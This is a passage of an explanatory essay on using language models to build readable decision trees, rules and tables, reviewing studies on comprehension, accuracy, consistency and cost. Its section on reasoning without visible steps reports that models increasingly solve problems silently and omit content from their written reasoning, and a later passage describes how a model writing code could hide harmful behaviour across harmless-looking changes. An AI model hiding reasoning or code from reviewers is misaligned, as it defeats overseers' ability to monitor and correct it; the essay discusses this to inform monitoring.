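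This is a form of concept leakage. It is hard to spot because people use words like "frail" loosely, and a score of 3 may seem as reasonable as a score of 2.

The customer service study suggests how much the scoring of conditions can contribute to the answer. Given a conversation's ten scores, a simple classifier identified which of six requests the customer was making, with an average F1 of 0.86. The same kind of classifier reached 0.66 when it used the conversation's word frequencies instead. As Wang notes, the comparison also reflects what the language model had already learned about language. Revising the dimensions and their definitions lowered a measure of error from 1.63 to 0.76 on separate conversations, although the classifier stayed equally simple.

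Precise definitions leave less room for hidden judgements. Wang's system defines every dimension and sets criteria for its scores, and the language model has to cite evidence from the conversation. For frailty, one criterion could be that the patient takes more than five seconds to walk four metres. The hospital could also ask the model to score frailty without mentioning surgery, and give it only the parts of the record relevant to frailty.

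The condition can be tested in the same way as the rule, by changing the tumour's position in a copy of the record and leaving everything about the patient's strength and mobility unchanged. The frailty score should stay the same. If it rises when the tumour is harder to reach, the model's assessment of the operation is affecting the score.

### Reasoning without visible steps

Language models are getting better at solving problems without writing down the steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

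One of the institute's tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing out steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could solve problems estimated to take them about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in normal use.

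OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where these abilities come from. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text more accurately, tend to reason better without written steps. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity is linked to reasoning without written steps and argues that all leading AI companies should publish data on this link for their own models.

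This makes language models less dependable at executing written rules. The arithmetic networks seem to have used the written step partly because bypassing it was harder. If large models behave similarly, a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its steps needs the rules in its prompt less. Three-layer networks are weak evidence for that, but they are a good reason to repeat intervention tests on each new model instead of relying on results from an older one.

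When a fixed program runs a decision tree, the tree produces the answer whether or not the model that wrote it showed its reasoning. A reader can follow the tests to see how a loan applicant was classified, without having to trust the model's explanation. But a reader can't tell from the tree why the model chose those tests. A model might include a test on postcode because postcodes predict repayment or because they separate ethnic groups, and the finished tree could be the same in both cases.

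It also matters when the model writes the structure. If it translates a single puzzle into logic, it can first work out an answer silently and then write premises that lead to it. A model that writes a tree for a whole task does so before new applicants arrive, so it can't adapt the tree to any one of them. Its silent reasoning can affect them only through the tree's tests and answers.

That protection is lost if a language model also scores the conditions for each new case. Even if a hospital fixed its frailty rule years in advance, the model could still reach a decision about each patient internally as it processes the record.

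## What people can read, check and change

When a fixed program executes a decision tree, anyone who studies the tree is studying what produces the answers. People hope to use this in several ways. They want to predict an answer by hand, find the reason for a decision, find what would have changed it, prove that the tree never makes a certain mistake, and correct a faulty branch. An invented tree of depth two, which sorts patients at a clinic, is small enough to try all of these:

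```
oxygen below 92%?
  yes -> urgent
  no  -> temperature above 39 °C?
           yes -> urgent
           no  -> routine
```

For example, a patient with an oxygen level of 95% and a temperature of 39.4 °C doesn't meet the first condition but meets the second, so a reader can predict the answer, "urgent", by making two comparisons.

The decision tree's path to "urgent" is "oxygen is at least 92% and temperature is above 39 °C". Only the temperature condition matters, because the tree's output would also have been "urgent" if the oxygen level had been lower. A clinic that reported the whole path would make a normal oxygen level look like part of the reason for urgency.

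Readers can find what would have changed the answer by comparing the patient with the paths that end differently. The only path to "routine" requires oxygen of at least 92% and a temperature of at most 39 °C. This patient fails only the temperature condition, so a low enough temperature would have changed the answer to "routine". A patient with the same fever and an oxygen level of 90% fails both conditions, so both values would have to change.

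Suppose the clinic wants a guarantee that the tree never sends a patient with oxygen below 92% to routine care. The path to "routine" requires at least 92%, so the guarantee holds for every possible patient, which no number of past records could establish. The tree can, however, send patients with a temperature below 35 °C to routine care. For example, it would send a patient with 96% oxygen and a temperature of 34 °C there, though that patient may be dangerously cold.

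The clinic can fix this by replacing one leaf with a new test:

```
before:  no  -> routine
after:   no  -> temperature below 35 °C?
                  yes -> urgent
                  no  -> routine
```

If someone adds a test for temperatures below 35 °C at one leaf of a medical decision tree, only patients who used to reach that leaf and are colder than 35 °C get a different answer. In a neural network, each weight contributes to many answers, so retraining the network on cold patients could also change its answers for others. Edits nearer the root of a tree can affect more patients. If the tree starts with an oxygen test, replacing that test could affect every patient.

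A program has to check larger structures, as in the proofs about the Pong tree and the Memory Reasoner's rulebooks. Such a proof covers only the values the tree receives, so if the clinic's oxygen sensor reads too high, the tree can still send a patient with low oxygen to routine care.

### How well people read trees

Real trees are larger than this one, and several experiments have measured how well people use them. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people up to 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The participants were data mining experts, students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, and a few other computer specialists.

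Experts and students could both easily follow a path through a tree. Experts classified 99% of cases correctly, and students also made few errors, though about three times as many. When they had to explain a classification, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. The gap was widest when they had to discover something new about unusual cases, where experts scored 89% and students 64%. So being able to follow a tree by hand is weak evidence that someone understands it as a whole.

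The depth of the leaf that a question was about affected people's performance more than any other property of the tree. In 13 of 18 comparisons, people took significantly longer to classify a case when its leaf was deeper. But when they rated how hard whole trees were to understand, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. These results are consistent because classifying a case requires following one path, while judging a tree requires considering all of them. A tree for everyday use can therefore be fairly large if the most common cases end near the root.

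Presentation mattered too. Piltaver and colleagues showed people pairs of trees and had them rate the difference on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Drawing of a tree over plain text | 2.31 |
| Tree with 4 leaves over tree with 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over random names | 1.54 |
| Orderly layout over random layout | 0.56 |

People may have preferred drawings partly because the survey had already accustomed them to that style. Still, language models usually write trees as plain text, and an ordinary program can easily turn that text into drawings.

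A tree may not even be the best format for its own content. The clinic's original tree can also be a decision table:

| Oxygen below 92% | Temperature above 39 °C | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | either | urgent |
| no | yes | urgent |
| no | no | routine |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Ordinary rules test one feature at a time, while oblique rules test combinations, such as whether income minus twice the debts exceeds some amount. People had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and clearly preferred them in a vote afterwards.

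All the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, and the models had only two possible answers. Since Piltaver and colleagues found large differences between students and experts on the harder tasks, the advantage of tables may not hold for experienced readers. Offering both formats is easy, because a program can convert a tree into a table without changing any answer.

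### New concepts slow readers more than length

People who design readable models often try to keep them short. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether length is what makes rules hard to use. They hand-wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend spices, or vegetables and grains, when an alien is calm and the weather is sunny.

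The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who got enough practice questions right and didn't take unusually long over a question. The results therefore describe people who could already do such tasks reasonably well. In three types of question, each person predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

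The researchers then estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A defined concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. Adding one concept slowed people down about as much as adding five or six lines. Concepts had a statistically clear effect on time in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

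In a study by Lage and colleagues, giving a repeated combination its own name and definition slowed people down by 8 seconds in the food setting and 13 in the medicine setting, compared with writing it out wherever it was needed. Programmers usually define repeated combinations this way, which shortens the rest of the text, but Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

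This matters for networks that define concepts by other concepts, as the hierarchical version of the Memory Reasoner does. Its rules can be short but slow to follow if readers must look up every concept in them. Familiar words such as "yellow" probably slow readers less than the combinations in this experiment, which people had never seen before.

Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict a recommendation, and got more of them wrong. So although a rule set contains everything needed to work out what would have changed a decision, readers may need a program to do it.

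### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions predicted the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments in the experiments.

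People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. So the researchers created an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The researchers found the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

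In the third experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. People had priced all the apartments themselves before learning there was a model, which may have made them look more closely at each one. The fourth experiment dropped that step, and the disadvantage returned. It was no longer statistically detectable when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The numbers in the formula probably drew attention away from the apartment itself.

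The participants were members of the public reading a linear formula, so the result may not carry over to specialists or to trees. A tree might distract less because it shows only a few tests for each case. But like the formula, a path through a tree leaves out anything it doesn't use. A clinician who follows the original clinic tree for a patient at 34 °C reads, correctly, that the oxygen is adequate and there is no high fever, but the path doesn't include a check for low temperature.

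The experiments also show how a readable model can make errors easier to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments would mislead the model because they had read its formula, and they note that such cases would have been harder to find with an opaque model. Checking for a temperature below 35 °C works the same way. Readability seems to help more with searching a model for faults before its release than with noticing a fault while deciding a case.

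In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants received predictions about business processes, along with explanations in different styles. They found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but no style significantly changed how confident they were in their decisions.

### Conditions that make no difference

A path through a decision tree can include conditions that its answer doesn't need, as with the oxygen condition in the clinic's tree. That tree answers "urgent" if a patient has low oxygen or a high fever. It tests oxygen first, so the path for a feverish patient with enough oxygen includes "oxygen is not low", although the high fever alone is sufficient. Testing fever first would instead add a needless "no high fever" to the path for patients with low oxygen alone. Every tree for "A or B" has this problem. The two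 separate rules "if low oxygen, then urgent" and "if high fever, then urgent" avoid it.

A path through a decision tree can include any number of unnecessary conditions. If any one of ten warning signs makes a case urgent, the tree has to test them one after another. A patient who has only the last sign follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which are irrelevant to the answer.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even the smallest possible decision tree for a task can include conditions that its predictions don't need. They found such conditions in trees from several learning programs, in trees optimised to be small and accurate, and in textbook examples. They warn that in medicine, these conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

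A program can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from a path. It checks the conditions one at a time and deletes each one if those remaining still rule out every path to a different answer. In the clinic's tree, deleting "oxygen at least 92%" leaves "temperature above 39 °C", which contradicts the only path to "routine", so the deletion is safe. If the temperature condition were deleted instead, a patient who met the remaining condition could still reach "routine", so it has to stay. Izza and colleagues prove that the running time grows only moderately with the size of the tree, and in practice it is negligible.

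They conclude that if being interpretable means having short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. That seems too strong, because the short explanation is easy to compute and needless conditions don't stop anyone from following the tree to its answer. But people who read reasons directly off the paths will often get reasons that are longer than necessary and sometimes misleading.

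Trees do better at showing what would have changed an answer. Izza and colleagues prove that each minimal explanation of what would have changed it corresponds exactly to the conditions on one of the tree's paths. A program can therefore list all the possible changes for a case, so readers would not have to answer the type of question that Lage and colleagues found hardest.

### Trees too large to read

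A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves because each level of tests doubles the number of branches. That makes 4 leaves at depth two, 1,024 at depth ten and more than a million at depth twenty. Many trees have far fewer leaves because most of their branches end early, as one does in the clinic's tree.

Some tasks leave no way to end a branch early. Suppose the right answer is "odd" or "even" depending on how many of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Changing any single input changes the answer, so a path that skipped an input would give the same answer in two cases that need different ones. Every path must therefore test all ten inputs, and the tree needs all 1,024 leaves. A program can do the same job in one line:

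```python
answer = "odd" if sum(inputs) % 2 == 1 else "even"
```

The length of a tree depends partly on what trees can express, so a language model that is allowed to write any program can sometimes write a shorter one. But programs with loops and memory are in general much harder than trees to check for every possible input.

Even in the huge tree, following one case takes only ten tests. But to find an unknown fault, a person would have to read the whole tree, which is impractical. The experiments with people provide little evidence about trees of this size. The largest tree in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had 11 leaves, while the trees that Yakushev and colleagues' agent built averaged about 21, and trees copied from networks that control simulated robots can have thousands.

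Ringer and Tokic pruned large decision trees that imitate trained networks, testing the tree after every cut. Their most successful procedure runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes a batch of the least-used nodes. If the reward then falls too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. It records every accepted cut and the resulting reward, so a reader can trace how the small tree came from the large one.

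On a spacecraft landing task, the selected steps they report include these:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the reward of the tree with 1,024. The dip at 116 leaves is hard to interpret, because rewards varied widely around these averages. Cutting back the tree didn't always lower performance, and on one task it occasionally raised the reward above that of the full tree. Ringer and Tokic judged readability only by the number of leaves and didn't ask anyone to read the trees.

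### Editing without knowing the reasons

Ringer and Tokic test the reward after each cut because some rarely used nodes turned out to be essential. A person editing a tree by hand could also delete an essential node. For example, if only one patient in a thousand arrives at a clinic with a temperature below 35 °C, the test for it will look useless in most months of records. Someone simplifying the tree might delete that test, since the tree doesn't show that it is essential.

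To edit a tree safely, people also need to know why its author chose each test, which the tree doesn't show. The 92% threshold could come from a medical guideline, a pattern in the clinic's own records, or a bed shortage that forced the clinic to turn people away. If it came from the clinic's records, people should recheck it when the clinic starts treating different patients. If it came from a bed shortage, they should remove it when the shortage ends.

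Notes kept while writing the tree, such as those by the agent in *Talking Trees*, can supply some of this, but they may be incomplete or wrong. A list of cases that the tree must always get right is more dependable, because a program can check the tree against it after every edit. If the list includes the patient at 34 °C, that check will fail when someone deletes the test for cold patients.

### Replacing networks with readable software

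Under a 2024 proposal called "constructability", language models would write whole AI systems as ordinary software, which would replace opaque networks. Training would mean changing the code rather than adjusting weights. A language model would propose small changes, and people, other models and automatic tests would review each one before it was accepted.

The first systems would be hybrids of small neural networks and readable code. To recognise a flower, for instance, one network could detect the petals and another the centre, and the code would combine their results. The powerful model that writes the code would stay isolated in a laboratory, and only the reviewed software would go into use. Supporters point to the chess program Stockfish, which already played better than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. Its developers had improved it for years through small, tested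 changes to its code.

The proposal depends on whether code can match large networks at tasks such as recognising images or using language. People have tried to write such programs for decades with limited success. Supporters reply that human programmers are slow and that models may succeed where people couldn't, but their own early flower recogniser was clearly less accurate than an ordinary small network.

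The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Zhang and colleagues support both sides. They beat trained networks on most of the games and control tasks, but for running and hopping they often just computed each action from recorded examples. Such a program is ordinary code, as the proposal requires, but people gain little from reading it.

The other main objection is size. Supporters estimate that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million of them. At ten lines of code per concept, a system with the same knowledge would need 100 million lines. They find this encouraging because companies already maintain software of roughly that size. But a reviewer reading one line per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 14 years to read it once.

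People could check the code that a network writes without reading all of it. Engineers check large systems by dividing them into modules, testing each one, and reviewing only what has changed. Models could do much of the reviewing and rewrite code that has become too long. Strict rules about what code may contain, such as a fixed limit on how many times each loop can run, would make automatic checks easier.

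These methods work well against honest mistakes but are less reliable if the model writing the code is trying to hide something, a possibility the proposal mostly sets aside. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write harmful code that looked innocent to a careful reader, and the winning entries were often only a few dozen lines long. A model could also spread harmful behaviour over several changes that each look harmless to a reviewer. Hiding such behaviour in a small decision tree is much harder, because a reader or a simple program can check every path.

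## Effects on the quality of decisions

A clinic that can read and correct its decision tree still needs to know whether the tree's decisions are good. Four measures matter. Accuracy is the share of cases decided correctly. Consistency means that the same case gets the same decision every time, even when it is worded differently. Performance on new kinds of cases is accuracy when the patients, forms or task differ from those used to build the system. Resource use is the data, computing and human work that the decisions require.

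A small decision tree can't fit many chance patterns, but it may also leave out real ones. A fixed program applies the tree the same way every time, so it also repeats the tree's mistakes. People can check readable conditions before using them somewhere new, but rigid conditions may fail on inputs that a language model would handle. Running a tree takes almost no computation, though finding a good one can take a lot of work.

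### The debate over accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate, contrary to what many researchers assume. She is mainly concerned with data whose features have a natural meaning, such as age or income. When such data is carefully prepared, she argues, neural networks often do no better than much simpler models.

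One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. A learning program called CORELS found these rules for the same task:

```
if age 18-20 and male:                     predict arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:        predict arrest
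else:                                      predict no arrest
```

The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases on records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a weak comparison, though, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition was a better test. The organisers asked for opaque models with explanations added afterwards, but Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well. One she helped build won a prize.

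Rudin thinks this happens because a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. People can also improve the data once they understand the model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

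Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, give a mathematical reason. They treat a simple rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each class, then

AUC of the rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the full model has a ROC AUC of 0.90. Noise with a tenth of the scores' variance lowers this only to 0.89, and noise with the same variance lowers it to 0.82. The formula assumes that the scores and the noise both follow normal distributions.

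Jung and colleagues also tested simple rules on 22 public datasets. Each rule used at most five features, with whole-number weights from −3 to 3. The rules had an average ROC AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for a random forest that used all the features (38 on average). This means the rules wrongly rank a random pair of cases with different outcomes 13% of the time, compared with 8% for the random forest. The researchers consider this gap small, but it could matter a great deal in medicine.

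Networks trained in advance for tabular data have strengthened the case against Rudin. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPFN-2.5 substantially outperforms tuned tree-based models on TabArena, a broad benchmark. These models include large ensembles, which are usually more accurate than a single readable tree. TabPFN also outperformed the trees in *Talking Trees* on most datasets. With two examples per class, LLMT and TabPFN performed almost equally well on average, but results on individual datasets varied widely. TabPFN classified 87.8% of brain tumour cases correctly, compared with 76.0% for LLMT, while on breast cancer LLMT scored 61.7% and TabPFN 51.0%.

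A tree may not be the best readable model either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, there was no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best, so anyone who needs a readable classifier has reason to try several kinds.

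Some methods make only part of a network's decision open to inspection. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of a pretrained table network with a weighted average of the answers in the training data. On 55 datasets, the modified network did about as well as existing networks of the same type. A doctor using it could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the new patient.

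Rudin is right that a readable model can match an opaque one, and it takes little effort to try a readable one first. But the best opaque models now clearly outperform readable ones on broad benchmarks, so a user can't assume that a tree will do as well.

### What a training score guarantees

A tree can classify its training cases well by luck. If it consists of tests from a short list, one can count the possible trees and limit how much luck could have contributed. Qiu and colleagues prove such a limit for LLMT. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's error rate on new cases is no higher than its error rate on the training cases plus

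margin = √( 2 × (ln P + ln(2/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, and P is the number of ways to fill the tree with tests. A full tree of depth three has seven tests. With 30 candidate tests,

P = 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24 ≈ 10.3 billion

and ln P is about 23.05. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margins are then

```
32 examples:     √(2 × 26.74 / 32)   = 1.29
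1,000 examples:  √(2 × 26.74 / 1000) = 0.23
```

The guarantee is uninformative with 32 examples because its upper limit on the error rate is at least 100%. With 1,000 examples, a tree that misclassifies 10% of its training cases has an error rate of at most 33% on new cases.

The proof has two flaws that partly cancel out. The inequality it relies on gives a margin half as large as the one given. The proof also assumes that the training examples don't affect the answers at the leaves, but a leaf keeps the answer from the examples when the language model isn't confident enough to change it. Correcting this assumption multiplies the number of possible trees by 2⁸, or 256, for two classes and eight leaves, which increases the margin. With both corrections, the margins are about 0.71 and 0.13.

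Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose when examples are few. They value it mainly for showing how strongly depth matters. Adding a fourth level raises the number of tests from 7 to 15 and the published margin for 1,000 examples from 0.23 to 0.32. Their experiments partly fit this pattern. On Nursery with 48 examples, accuracy was 84.0% at depth three, 78.8% at four and 74.2% at five. A tree of depth two reached only 74.0%, presumably because it was too simple.

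Testing the finished tree on new cases is more informative, because the inequality then has to cover only one tree instead of billions. With 100 new cases, the margin is about 0.14. Both guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same source as the examples.

### The same case twice

Unlike a fixed program that runs a tree, a language model may give different answers to the same input, even without random sampling. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JAMS*, compared ways of having small language models choose from a list of options. When they reran the same methods on 2,187 questions, between 97.3% and 100% of the answers stayed the same. Processing many requests at once caused tiny differences in the calculations, which were enough to swap options with nearly equal probabilities.

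A model's answers vary more when it samples its words, as chatbots usually do. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, repeatedly asked models for the probability of an event. When the models answered without written reasoning, two replies to the same prompt gave exactly the same number only about half the time. Many of these differences may be too small to change a decision.

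The order of the options can also affect accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a task with four options, two methods that averaged over several orders were right 66.4% and 70.1% of the time. None of the existing methods that used a single order exceeded 59.8%. The methods differed in other ways, so order may not explain the whole gap.

A tree can give different answers for patients whose conditions are practically the same, such as those with temperatures of 39.0 °C and 39.1 °C when the threshold is 39 °C. Rudin also notes that a small change in the data can lead an algorithm to a completely different model with similar accuracy. A hospital that generated a new tree every month might therefore treat identical patients differently from one month to the next.

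### Acting on a stated probability

A language model can also be inconsistent within a single reply, by stating one probability and acting as if it believed another. Yamin and colleagues studied this with decisions that have a simple correct rule. If acting needlessly has one cost and failing to act when necessary has another, the model should act when its probability is at least

threshold = cost of needless action / (cost of needless action + cost of failing to act)

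In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. A student should therefore receive support when the predicted chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A predicted chance of 20% is above this threshold, so that student should receive support.

The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 datasets. They first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone, then varied the costs and the wording without changing the evidence, for example by describing the choice as insurance or as a bet. When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The models' probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 once costs appeared, after allowing for random variation.

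Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own probability with the decision that follows from it. This reduced contradictions in all six models, but they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when tested on types of wording absent from training. Models that learned to write out the calculation did better, and three of them erred in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording.

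This training teaches a model to follow a rule without a program to execute it. A program given the probability and the two costs would never contradict the probability, but it would still need a model to find the costs in the text and notice when one was missing. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93%.

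For five of the six models, the most accurate system used one trained model to check whether both costs were present and pass complete cases to another, which made the decision. Such a system handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly. It is in effect a decision tree with a single test, in which language models supply both the test result and the final decision.

These results measure whether the model's decisions fit its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. A model that badly underestimates the risk of dropping out could get a perfect score and still make bad decisions for many students.

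### Options, criteria and weights

Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trained models to write a more detailed structure before they answer. The model states the question, lists the options and criteria, and gives each criterion a weight. It then scores each option on each criterion and computes

total = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose someone choosing between two flats gives rent a weight of 5 and commuting 3. Flat A scores 4 on rent and 2 on commuting, for a total of 26. Flat B scores 2 and 5, for a total of 25, so the model should recommend flat A. If the weight for commuting rises to 4, the totals become 28 and 30, and flat B wins, so a reader can see how much the recommendation depends on the weights.

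Jansen trained five sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on 100 decision problems. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model of the same size.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Problems with every calculation correct | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| 2 | 15 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| 4 | 65 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
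| 9 | 87 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| 27 | 95 of 100 | 61 of 100 |

The judge preferred the smallest model's answers in 98 of the 100 problems, but the model also made calculation errors in 98, so accurate arithmetic can't explain the preference. The judge may have liked the answers because they were fuller, or the model may have learned to give better answers from its training examples, which the 27-billion-parameter model had written. The largest model's gain is harder to explain by learning from a stronger model, but it was also the smallest gain.

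The comparison doesn't show that this format is better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, because Jansen didn't train a second set of models on ordinary reasoning about the same problems. The judge's preference is also weaker evidence than agreement with a known right answer. An ordinary program could do the arithmetic without error, but the weights and scores would still be the model's judgements, and they could hide other reasons, as the hospital's frailty score could.

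### Rules that never apply again

Rules can be very accurate on one task and useless on another. In JAMS, a coding agent writes programs that control how a language model is used, for example how often to query it and how to combine its replies. Hu and colleagues ran a pilot study without restrictions on what the programs could contain. For one task, controlling household devices, the agent wrote about 250 lines of rules that read the request, the device states and the room names directly. These rules solved 96.9% of the held-out cases with almost no calls to the language model. An existing method made 3,070 calls and solved none of them.

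The researchers then tested the programs on JevBench, a benchmark of 231 questions that had not been used to write the rules. None of the task-specific rules applied to any of the questions. Accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, but all of the gain came from the parts of the programs that queried the model.

The held-out household cases couldn't reveal this problem because they had the same format as the training cases. They tested the rules on new requests, but not on new kinds of tasks.

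For the main search, the researchers allowed only programs that relied on the language model and contained no task-specific rules. Automatic tests renamed input fields, reworded instructions and shuffled options, and a second language model reviewed the code. Together, these checks rejected all 26 programs from the pilot. The best program from the new search averaged 60.0% on six unseen tasks across five language models, compared with 55.6% for the strongest existing method.

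However, it solved only 9.1% of cases on average on the household task. A company whose devices always send requests in the same format would be much better off with the 250 lines of rules, which are a poor choice only for someone who wants a general method.

A program can detect when no if-then rule applies and pass the case to a language model or a person. A decision tree doesn't allow this check because every case reaches a leaf, including the clinic's patient at 34 °C.

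Neural networks can also fail on new kinds of cases. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* cites a benchmark in which TabPFN v2 was among the models that performed poorly when the available features changed. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment. Such a network could become less accurate at a hospital with different machines. A readable condition about that word would have been easy to spot and remove.

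### The cost of a decision

LLMT took 16 to 20 seconds to build a tree on each of three datasets. Written policies for games can need far fewer practice steps than trained networks. But Billa and colleagues found that readable methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train than standard methods. Rudin writes that readable models often need experts to choose suitable features and restrictions. She considers this work worthwhile for important decisions, where the harm from a flawed model would outweigh the extra effort.

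Simple rules also save work each time someone uses them, because people have less information to collect and enter. If each of COMPAS's 130 items has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will have at least one error. With the three items that the CORELS rules need, about 3% will.

### A rule for judges

Jung and colleagues estimated what would happen if judges followed a simple rule when deciding whom to release before trial. They used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city. Judges in these cases released 69% of defendants without bail and required bail from the rest. About 13% of all defendants missed a later court date.

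To build the rule, the researchers fitted a statistical model to two features, age and the number of court dates missed in the past. They rescaled the model's weights and rounded them to whole numbers. A defendant gets 0 to 8 points for age and 0 to 10 for missed dates, and the rule recommends release without bail if the total is below 10.5. The points amount to four if-then rules:

| Age | Release without bail if the defendant has missed |
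|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | no court dates |
| 26 to 30 | at most one |
| 31 to 50 | at most two |
| 51 or older | any number |

Under this rule, judges would release 84% of defendants without bail. About half as many people would have to post bail, and the estimated share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features did almost no better.

The rule does well partly because judges were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, although they saw similar mixes of cases. Judges released young defendants with at least four missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

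No judge used the rule in this study. The researchers used data on similar defendants to estimate what would have happened if those who had to post bail had been released without it. Judges may have noticed warning signs that the records don't contain. To check how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled or halved the odds of missing court and also affected the judge's decision. This typically changed the estimates by about half a percentage point. With a trait that tripled the odds, the change was about one point.

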